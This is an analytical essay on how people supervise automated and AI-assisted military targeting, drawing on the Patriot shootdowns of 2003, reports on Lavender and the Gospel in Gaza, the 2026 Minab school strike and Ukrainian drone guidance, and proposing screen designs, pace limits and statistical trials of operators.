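Unlike the people in the Vincennes case, who misread accurate data, crews of the American Patriot system trusted the system's incorrect classifications during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Crews usually chose its automatic mode, in which it was an autonomous weapon system and they could only veto its attacks.

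On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot classified missiles partly by their flight path. The Tornado's descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile because they were broad enough to cover the many available worldwide, not just the few that Iraq might have had.

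The Tornado also didn't respond to the battery's electronic query about whether it was friendly, probably because its transponder had lost power without any warning to the aircrew. A second, simpler code might have identified it, but the battery hadn't loaded that code. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider air picture.

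The crew had about one minute to decide, four times the 15-second veto window that Cummings and colleagues describe for Patriot's automatic mode. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats but included little on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The crew also believed a missile was heading for their radar, which gave them a reason not to wait.

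According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US Central Command investigation attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and was not negligent. The British inquiry accepted that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, but it listed those rules, the classification criteria and the training among eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident because transponders will keep failing.

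After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired again. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody returned them to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

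The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. An explanation of why the software had reported a missile might not have helped him, because he misunderstood the effect of his own order.

Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it thought he had enough evidence to abort. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew even knew the interceptor was heading for an F/A-18. If he is right, even a working abort command would not have helped, because the crew had no reason to use it.

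The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operated largely automatically, that operators had learned to trust its software, and that this suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days of the war, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software had mistaken one mission in every 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile alarms would have been false, even though it would have been right about friendly aircraft more than 99.9% of the time.

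The board called for more operator control. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco studied the shootdowns at the request of an Army general who worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006), they argue that adding an operator isn't enough, because monitoring an automated system is a different job from operating one by hand and often takes more training. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had instead reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews.

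Patriot's record against ballistic missiles supports the case for automation. It successfully engaged eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and people can't calculate such interceptions themselves. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. This protected aircraft, but according to Hawley it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because permission often couldn't arrive in time to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq had no ballistic missiles left to fire.

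Hawley also reports that the Army later added oversight to engagement decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But the Army didn't lengthen training substantially, and he still thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The evidence about Israel's targeting software is much weaker. In November 2023, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In April 2024, they reported on Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Both are decision-support systems. People ordered the strikes, and separate aircraft carried them out.

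The Israeli military has acknowledged the Gospel and said that it extracts intelligence quickly and produces recommendations for an analyst, with the aim of a complete match between its recommendation and the analyst's identification. A match is evidence of accuracy only if the analyst reaches a conclusion independently, because an analyst who accepts every recommendation also produces a complete match. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

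The journalist Yuval Abraham based the Lavender report on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked with such tools. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

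According to these sources, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. If that rate applied to all 37,000, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A check on whether the target is a man can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man whose only link to Hamas is that a relative gave him an old phone.

The sources also described a tool that alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. They said the bombing sometimes came hours later, after he had left, and killed only his family. A careful review of whether the man was a militant would not have protected anyone in those cases, because it was the information about his location that was out of date.

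The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said military procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm.

The Guardian published its own account on the same day, but it relied on the same six officers, so it wasn't independent corroboration. The newspaper later reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find new suspected militants in Gaza during the 2021 war. The lecture supports the claim that Israel had built the kind of tool it denied using, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the results after October 2023.

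After interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had greatly loosened its safeguards at the start of the war and let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. This makes the officers' broader description more believable. The 20-second figure still rests on anonymous testimony and may describe a few people in a few units over a few weeks. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file would show how long reviews took, but Israel hasn't published any.

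If the six officers are right, operators lacked the information to review targets properly, lacked the time, and were not required to understand why Lavender had chosen someone. The military's account contradicts all three points. Neither account gives much information about whether a junior analyst could refuse a target without consequences.

### The strikes on Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to recommend targets and weapons. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

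American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Accounts differ on how many the software proposed. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, says it generated hundreds of strike coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets. The pace of the strikes doesn't show how long each review took, because planners may have reviewed many targets in parallel or before the war.

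On that first day, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 157 to at least 168, and most of the dead were children. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall had separated the two since at least 2016, and the school had its own website.

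American records still listed the building as military. According to The Decoder, which summarises newspaper reports on the inquiry, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database, and the 2019 note never reached commanders.

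The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October 2026, so accounts of its findings come from officials speaking to journalists. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says officials named several causes. President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians, and some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

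If the last claim is correct, the staff made an error of omission, treating the lack of a warning as evidence that the target was sound. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. So the staff may have relied on Maven for a check that, according to Palantir, it was never meant to perform. After the attack, Palantir built tools that re-examine intelligence for inconsistencies.

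How much AI contributed is still unproven:

- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human made the final decision.
- Former officials cited by Military Times blamed humans, because people had supplied Maven with outdated data.
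- The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the published reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. The head of US Central Command said that people keep the final authority over what to strike and when.

These accounts can all be true. Maven may have recommended a site because people had failed to correct its record, and a person may then have approved it. Even if a person made the final decision, AI may have contributed, since recommendations are meant to influence that decision.

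A better test is whether the strike would have happened without the software. It might have, because the error was in the database and a planner working with paper files could have copied the same coordinates. But a slower campaign would have hit fewer targets on the first day and left more time for vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the school, though a former intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

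Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. That figure is worrying, but it probably isn't relevant to Minab, where nobody has shown that software misread an image. Better image recognition wouldn't have removed the old database entry. A reviewer needed to see its date and know that more recent evidence contradicted it.

Commanders had formal authority to remove the school from the list, and an easy way to do so until launch. Some Tomahawks can also change targets in flight, but there is no public account of whether anyone was watching the school or could have redirected these missiles. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Its report isn't binding and doesn't establish what the software did.

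### Ukraine's drones after the lock

Many Ukrainian attack drones carry terminal guidance, which is software for the last part of the flight. A pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and locks the software onto it. The software then steers the drone into the target even if the radio link is lost, as often happens just before impact because of jamming, hills or buildings. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in 2025 that such autonomy could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

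A person selects the target for these drones, so they aren't autonomous weapon systems in the sense used here. They are closer to fire-and-forget missiles. A drone that also searched for its own target after losing contact would be autonomous.

Pilots still choose targets partly because software often can't find them. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This gives armies a reason to keep the pilot only until the software improves.

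Until the weapon locks onto a target, the pilot can call off the attack by flying away. After that, the pilot can abort only if the weapon has a command to release the target and the link still works. The software is designed for situations where jamming has cut the link, and in those the pilot can't stop the attack. There is little public information on which models have a release command or how often pilots use it.

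If a pilot locks onto the army truck from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres a second (an assumed speed), it hits 20 seconds later. With a working link, a pilot who sees the family climb in might have time to release the lock. If the link is lost, the pilot can't see the family or stop the attack. Before terminal guidance, a drone that lost its link at that point would often have missed, so jamming sometimes prevented a strike by accident. Terminal guidance software keeps the drone on target after the link is lost, which avoids wasting drones but also means jamming no longer prevents strikes in this way.

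Still, committing for 20 seconds to a truck that the pilot has just seen is much safer than a six-hour search for buses. The danger would be greater if the lock had a longer range or the software could choose a new target after losing the first.

The cases compare as follows on the five conditions for stopping an unlawful strike:

| Case | Information | Understanding | Time | Authority | Means of stopping |
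|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Failed: altitude was on the consoles but didn't reach the captain | Failed | Short, but enough to check altitude | Held for the captain | Held until launch |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Failed | Failed | About a minute, probably enough to wait | Held | Held until launch |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Failed: the missile was false | Failed: the order had an effect its giver didn't intend | Disputed | Held | Held, including in flight |
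| Lavender | Failed, if the six officers are right | Failed, if they are right | Failed, if they are right | Not known | Not known |
| Minab | Failed | Probably failed, if staff expected Maven to flag old data | Shortened, according to officials | Held for commanders | Held until launch; not known afterwards |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance | Held until the link fails | Not known | Seconds after the lock | Not known | Fails without a link |

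In the three cases that official investigators reconstructed in public, somebody had the ability and authority to stop the attack but didn't know that they needed to. An abort button would not have helped in any of these cases, although it can matter in others, such as terminal guidance.

### The attacks that people stopped

These cases can't show how often human review fails, because investigators study the attacks that operators failed to stop. If 100 wrong attacks begin and operators stop 90, investigators examine the other ten and find that the operator failed every time. They would find the same thing if only ten wrong attacks had begun and operators had stopped none.

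When an operator stops an attack, there is no wreckage and often no written record. An operator who looks again at a truck, sees a family and rejects the target may press a button and move on to the next one. Captain Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles is on record only because he fired a minute or two later. If Flight 655 had turned away in that time, his decision would have saved 290 people, and hardly anyone would know about it. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot "close calls" in 1991, when the system misidentified friendly aircraft without shooting any down, but he doesn't say what prevented the shootdowns.

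The best-known case of a person rejecting a machine's false alarm happened on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the satellite reports.

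The computer gave Petrov no explanation for reporting a launch, so he used what he knew about the system's reliability and about how a real attack would look. The Patriot crews lacked this kind of understanding because their training hadn't prepared them for false alarms. But Petrov's job was to report on a warning, not control a weapon, and his superiors might have stopped a retaliatory launch without him. Much of the story also depends on his own recollections, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Since an incident that could have led to nuclear war took that long to become public, most cases of operators rejecting a strike on a truck will probably never be reported.

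Armies do publicise some attacks that they call off. In 2021, Israel released footage of an air strike in Gaza that its forces called off after seeing children. Such videos show that people can stop attacks when they have a clear picture and enough time. But the army chooses which videos to release, so they can't be used to estimate how often people succeed, just as disasters can't be used to estimate how often people fail. The videos also seldom show whether software had recommended the target.

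Many failures are missing from the record too. The strike on the school at Minab killed well over 100 people, and the school had a website and a playground visible in satellite images, so journalists could establish what it was. If software wrongly marks one man as a militant and a bomb kills him at home, the army may count him as a militant, and nobody else may have the evidence to correct the count. The public record omits both successes and undiscovered mistakes, so it could make human review look worse or better than it is.

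Patriot's use in 2003 comes closest to providing a rate. Hawley counts 11 engagements of targets the system classified as missiles. Two of them destroyed friendly aircraft, so about 18% of the engagements were wrong. That figure reflects the crews and the software together. To measure the crews' contribution, researchers would also need to know how many false missiles appeared on their screens and how many of those they refused to engage. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives neither number.

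## How interfaces and pace could be designed and tested

Wartime records omit most of the attacks that operators stop, so an army must test its operators to learn how reliably they would stop an unlawful one. It can do that only if its requirements are specific enough for a system to fail, because a supplier can describe almost any screen as "understandable" and almost any button as "timely".

The five conditions for saving the family in the truck could become these requirements, with invented numbers:

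| Condition | Requirement | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Any report of civilians near the target reaches the operator within three seconds | Someone in the force has the report and the operator doesn't get it in time |
| Understanding | The operator knows what the software detected and what it can't detect | Operators questioned during a trial think it has checked for passengers |
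| Time | At least 95% of reviews end while the operator can still stop the attack | A trial doesn't support that percentage |
| Authority | The operator can stop the attack alone and explain later | The software or the orders require a superior's consent |
| Means | The stop command works, and the operator can see that it worked | The weapon continues, or the screen reports a stop that hasn't happened |

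The army fails the first requirement if another unit's drone crew sees the family and can't tell the operator, even if the operator's own equipment works perfectly.

### What the screen should show

The screen needs to show the age and source of each piece of information. For the truck, it might show "video from the munition, 2 seconds old" beside "identified as army vehicle from a phone intercept, 40 minutes old". For a building, the important date is the last time anyone checked what it was used for. If the screen for the school at Minab had shown only the date someone loaded the record into the software, an old entry could have looked new. A tester can insert a ten-year-old record and fail any screen that makes it look current. Most of the work falls to the people who maintain the databases, because they have to record the date of each check before the screen can show it.

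The screen should show uncertainty as an error rate from tests on similar cases, such as "wrong about 18% of partly hidden vehicles", and list anything the sensors can't detect. It should also mark nearby schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and show their distance from the weapon's likely blast. If the map is blank, the screen has to show whether a check found no protected sites or nobody has checked the area, because operators may otherwise assume that an unchecked area has none.

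After approval, the operator mainly needs to know what has changed. The screen could show the image from the moment of approval beside the current one, with a note such as "three people entered the vehicle 8 seconds ago". This requires good sensors, and shadows or animals will sometimes trigger false alerts.

The screen should also count down the time left to abort, allowing for delays in receiving reports and sending commands. Suppose the munition reports that it can still turn away for another 15 seconds, but the report is three seconds old and a command takes two seconds to arrive. The operator has ten seconds to send the command, so a countdown that started at 15 would still show five seconds when it was too late to abort.

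When the operator presses stop, the screen should separately confirm that the command was sent, that the weapon received it, and that the weapon turned away. If no confirmation arrives, the operator can try another radio channel. The screen should also show what the system will do next if nobody intervenes. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 might have chosen differently if his screen had shown that they would fire at once.

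All these items compete for the operator's attention. In the convoy experiment, the benefit of giving reasons disappeared when the software also showed the age of its information. A designer could keep the countdown and the stop control visible at all times and show the other items only when something is old, uncertain or different. A trial would need to test whether that layout works better.

### Limits on pace

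Even an excellent screen won't help an operator who has 20 seconds for each target. An army could limit the pace with four rules:

| Rule | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on recommendations per reviewer | Eight an hour, if a review takes five minutes and reviewers are busy at most 70% of the time | More reviewers or fewer attacks |
| No attack when time runs out | An unanswered request lapses | Some lawful attacks don't happen |
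| A second reviewer for doubtful cases | Someone who decides before seeing the first reviewer's answer | One more review for each doubtful case |
| Automatic return for approval | The munition circles if people approach the target | Delay, fuel and false alarms |

The cap may be easier to staff than it seems. Five-minute reviews of 1,000 targets, roughly the number American forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran, would take about 83 hours. If reviewers are busy at most 70% of the time, finishing in a day would require five on duty around the clock, or 15 people in eight-hour shifts. Half-hour reviews would require 90 people. Both numbers are small for a campaign of that size. The specialists and fresh satellite images that reviewers need to settle doubts may be scarcer. The software should enforce the cap by holding back further recommendations, because a commander in a hurry may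 not enforce it.

If 5% of reviews run over the time limit, a rule that cancels an attack when time runs out would stop about one in 20 attacks on lawful targets. A parked truck can go back into the queue, but a rocket launcher may fire before it is reviewed again. The rule would be reckless for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, so the military would have to exempt those and rely on limits set in advance.

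Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 of every 100 bad recommendations. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 16. But if the screen gives no hint of the problem in 20 of the 100, both will miss those 20 and about five of the others, so 25 will get through. The rule for choosing which cases get a second review also matters. The record for the school at Minab may have looked ordinary, so a rule that relied on the first reviewer's doubts might not have sent it to anyone else. It would be better to send cases with an old record, a protected site nearby or a partly hidden target, plus a random sample of cases that look fine. If one case in ten gets a second review, the reviewing workload rises by about 10%, but the second review has to happen before the weapon is on its final approach.

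Automatic return for approval suits a munition that can circle while the operator decides. The software could return the attack to the operator if people come near the target, if the vehicle enters a town, or if the last identification is more than ten minutes old. But if it returns 30 of every 100 attacks and only one of those 30 reveals civilians, operators may soon approve by habit. Sensors also miss some relevant information, such as a phone call from the bus company. Other people who have such information, such as the crew of a surveillance drone, should therefore be able to suspend the attack until the operator has looked again. Some suspensions will be mistakes, and some lawful targets will get away.

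### Two existing designs

Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, whose submarine scenario illustrated highlighting, also designed screens for guarding a military camp. In the camp scenario, an airborne sensor detects a group of people approaching. The software classifies them as people with high confidence but can't distinguish playing from running, and it gives digging a somewhat lower score. It reports that more information is needed, so the officer turns a camera on the group and sees children playing. Meanwhile, a vehicle has turned towards the camp. Its picture blinks red until the officer clicks on it, and the software logs the click.

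Requiring a click makes officers less likely to miss an alert, but they can click without reading it. The interface could instead require the officer to choose what has changed, such as "vehicle turned" or "people nearby". That would take a few more seconds, so it is appropriate only when the attack can be delayed. No alert should block the stop control.

In another of their scenarios, an enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school. The operator asks a chat assistant whether the vehicle is an eligible target, and the assistant answers that it isn't, because of the school. That answer follows the force's own procedures, which here are stricter than IHL's rule of proportionality. A drone later finds wounded soldiers by the vehicle, and the assistant again advises against an attack.

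The same assistant tells the operator when an enemy convoy has become a valid target. The operator "verifies this" and approves, but the scenario leaves out how the operator verifies it. An operator who gets a plain yes to a legal question has little reason to keep thinking. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB also acknowledge that an assistant that looks up documents may give bad advice if those documents are outdated or wrong.

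*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian tool that looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator that a person or object can't be targeted. It also displays the probability of blast damage and its own confidence. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework for it, which the team reviews every six months.

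This is a better starting point for protecting civilians than software that only looks for targets. But it could still lead to errors of omission, because it would not flag a family under a canvas roof.

Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB present only designs and report no trials with operators. The Athena AI team made "improved ethical decision making" a core measure of success. Roberson and colleagues mention an independent evaluation by human-factors researchers at Australia's defence science agency but give no results, and Bornstein works for the company that makes the tool. Their account explains how a careful team built the tool but doesn't establish how many unlawful attacks it would prevent.

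### Testing operators and software together

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, the summary of a session at a summit in Seoul, that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check whether people can do so. They point out that a system with 95% reliable software may perform worse than one with 90% reliable software if its operators struggle to correct it. For example, if operators catch 10% of the first system's errors, they will approve 45 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. If they catch 60% of the second system's errors, they will approve 40.

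Testers usually run AI through huge numbers of cases, but Helmer and colleagues expect to get at best tens of human participants for most systems. They offer no pass marks or sample sizes. A trial of a munition that asks for approval and can still turn away afterwards might work like this:

1. The army picks operators at random from the units that will use the munition. The supplier's own demonstrators don't take part.
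2. They review targets at the fastest pace the army plans to use, some of them late in a night shift. They also have to answer chat messages, cope with jamming and deal with a superior who tells them to hurry.
3. Testers plant unlawful attacks among the lawful ones: a farmer's truck labelled as an army vehicle, a family that climbs in after approval, a school with an old military record, and a bus whose return to its company only a phone call reveals.
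4. A planted case counts as a success only if the operator refuses it or the munition turns away in time. A late abort is a failure, and so is a case in which the army had the decisive information but never passed it on.
5. Operators must also approve at least 90% of the lawful targets, so that they can't pass by rejecting everything.

Tests in which jamming cuts the link assess the munition as well as the operator. Such a test counts as a success if the munition breaks off the attack by itself when it stops receiving a signal.

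### How many planted cases are enough

To claim with 95% confidence that operators stop at least 95% of unlawful attacks, the army would need to see them stop 59 test attacks in a row. If their true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of stopping *n* in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 attacks and 4.8% for 59. Operators whose true rate is 95% or lower would therefore stop 59 in a row less than one time in 20, which meets the standard for 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a claim of 99% would take 299 straight successes.

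Ten straight successes would prove very little, because operators who stop only 80% of unlawful attacks would manage that about 11% of the time.

A test that allows no misses is also hard on good operators. If their true rate is 98%, they have only a 30% chance of stopping 59 in a row. Allowing a miss or two requires more cases but makes the test fairer, with the same protection against passing a bad system:

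| Planted cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% | Chance of passing if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |

The army must choose the row before the trial. If it starts with 59 cases and adds more whenever an operator misses one, a bad system gets extra chances to pass.

A trial with 124 planted cases could give four to each of 31 operators. If one case in 20 is unlawful, each operator reviews 80 cases, which takes about two shifts at five minutes a case. The whole trial would need 62 operator-shifts, a modest amount of work for a weapon that an army plans to use for years. If only one case in 100 were unlawful, which may be more realistic and would make operators less alert, the trial would take five times as long.

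Because late aborts count as failures, passing the test also supports the claim that operators stop at least 95% of unlawful attacks in time. To support that claim for the 15-second window alone, all 124 cases would have to involve civilians who appear after approval, and the abort would have to take effect within 15 seconds in at least 122 of them.

These calculations optimistically treat each case as independent. A careless operator may miss several, so four cases from one person provide less information than one case from each of four people. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per operator and ρ is the correlation between them. With four cases per operator and a correlation of 0.1, 124 cases provide only as much information as about 95 independent ones, so the army would need more operators.

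A system can also pass overall when operators perform poorly under certain conditions. If 12 of the 124 cases involved jamming and operators failed in two of those 12, the system would still pass with a failure rate of one in six under jamming. The army should either run the full number of cases under jamming or forbid attacks when the link is unreliable.

### Weapons reviews and contracts

A test matters only if failing it has consequences. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". If the munition passes with a working link but fails under jamming, the reviewer could approve it only for use with a working link.

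A poor test result wouldn't necessarily make the weapon illegal, because a munition that is dangerous on a busy road may be lawful against warships far out at sea. Article 36 sets no pass mark, and each state reviews its own weapons. The article binds only parties to the Protocol, although the American directive separately requires realistic testing. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that some military AI may not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare at all. A state could use that argument to skip reviewing software that only recommends targets.

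A purchase contract can set exact numerical requirements for such software. Goussac and Boulanin want armies to write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids, because adding safeguards later may be difficult. They also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, and to be able to check suppliers' claims independently. The contract could require a test with 124 planted cases and at most two misses. It could also let the buyer choose the cases, keep them secret, and withhold payment until the system passes. It would have to divide responsibility as well, because the supplier can fix a slow abort command but only the army can fix poor training or a shortage of reviewers.

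Some governments have taken steps in this direction. Goussac and Boulanin report that a 2022 American plan calls for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens when buyers can't use a system in line with the defence department's ethical principles. In November 2025, Britain launched a platform that evaluates AI models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A model could do well on all four even if its operators can't catch its mistakes.

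Fielding weapons quickly leaves less time to test them carefully. An American programme announced in 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, a process that usually takes several years. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products, which reportedly undergo a legal and ethical review, though few details are public. An army fighting for its country's survival may reasonably accept a smaller trial, but it should then claim less about what the trial shows and use the weapon in fewer places.

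Armies can draw planted cases from *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), which sets possible uses of autonomous weapons in two fictional wars. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published it in June, having first listed it as *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue*. One scenario involves securing a road where it is unclear who is a civilian. Users can change conditions such as civilian presence, the reliability of intelligence and the state of communications. Each condition has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version.

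Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that users can start from an intended use and work back to the technical features that would make it lawful. In the bus scenario, the intended use is to destroy army buses on a public road. In the adverse version, a bus returns to civilian use while the enemy is jamming the link. One resulting requirement is that the munition must break off its attack if it loses contact. The scenarios leave all legal conclusions to their users. They cover only autonomous weapons, so an army would have to adapt them for targeting software. UNODA lists four workshops in which Geneva delegates could work through the scenarios during the talks that ended in September. Such discussions can help an army write a requirement, but the army would need a trial with operators to find out whether a system meets it.

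### Secrecy, updates and combat

Suppliers may refuse to reveal how their software works, and Goussac and Boulanin list commercial secrecy among the obstacles to assessing it. A trial with planted cases mostly avoids the problem, because testers need only the finished system and its results, not the code. Military secrecy is harder to overcome. If an enemy learned that operators often fail to recognise one kind of decoy, it would use that decoy. An army could publish the protocol, the number of cases and whether the system passed, and let independent reviewers with security clearance see the rest. The public would have to trust those reviewers, but it could at least tell whether a test had taken place and how demanding it was.

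Software may also change after it passes. The Protocol doesn't define "new", so states can disagree about whether an update needs another legal review. Some suppliers now sell AI as a service and update it continuously. Helmer and colleagues argue that armies must retest, quickly and in the war zone if necessary, when the context of use or the environment changes.

A full trial for every monthly update would take 744 operator-shifts a year, mostly from people the army needs elsewhere. To use fewer shifts, testers could run each update on thousands of recorded cases without operators. They would repeat the human trial if the software made new kinds of mistakes, or if the display, the abort command or the number of weapons per operator changed. The contract could require the supplier to announce every change and keep the last approved version available.

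Delaying an update can also lead to deaths. If engineers fix a fault that makes the software label buses as army trucks, operators shouldn't have to use the faulty version for another month. The army could release the update at once, with a lower cap on recommendations and no attacks near civilians until the trial is over.

The most serious objection to this testing is that it can't reproduce combat. Operators in a trial know that nobody will die, the enemy isn't inventing new deceptions, and the ship isn't turning hard enough to throw books off the desks. An interception rate of 95% in a trial could easily fall to 80% in battle. Helmer and colleagues also say that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate how people will behave with these systems.

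Trials differ from combat, but that is a poor reason to field a system that fails even in a trial. Most of the differences, such as fear and exhaustion, would make operators perform worse in combat, although some people might check more carefully when lives depend on it. Operators may also be unusually alert in a trial because they know they are being tested. Airport security reduces that problem by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. An army could do the same with targeting software during exercises, but doing so in a live campaign would risk sending a fictional target to a real aircraft.

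Trials can also expose software faults. If testers had presented Patriot crews with a friendly aircraft descending steeply with a failed transponder, they might have discovered before the war that the software could classify such an aircraft as a missile.

### Logs for investigators and information for operators

A log should include what the operator saw and when, how long the operator had each case open, the software version, and every command and whether the weapon received it. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, because the unit may have reasons to get rid of its own.

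None of this necessarily helps the operator in time. The computers on USS Vincennes recorded that the airliner was climbing, while the captain believed it was descending. A system could meet a contract that requires only "traceability" by recording mistakes without helping the operator prevent them. The contract should specify separately what the system must record and what it must show the operator while there is still time to abort.

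Logs can also mislead investigators. In the German design, a logged click on a blinking alert doesn't prove that the officer understood it. A supplier or commander could still use the log to blame an officer who had 40 other alerts that minute. To judge the click fairly, investigators also need a record of the officer's workload and of who set the pace.

Logs can protect people in later attacks if someone reads them soon enough. If the median review time falls from five minutes to 20 seconds during a morning, a supervisor who sees the figures at noon can lower the cap or bring in more reviewers that afternoon.
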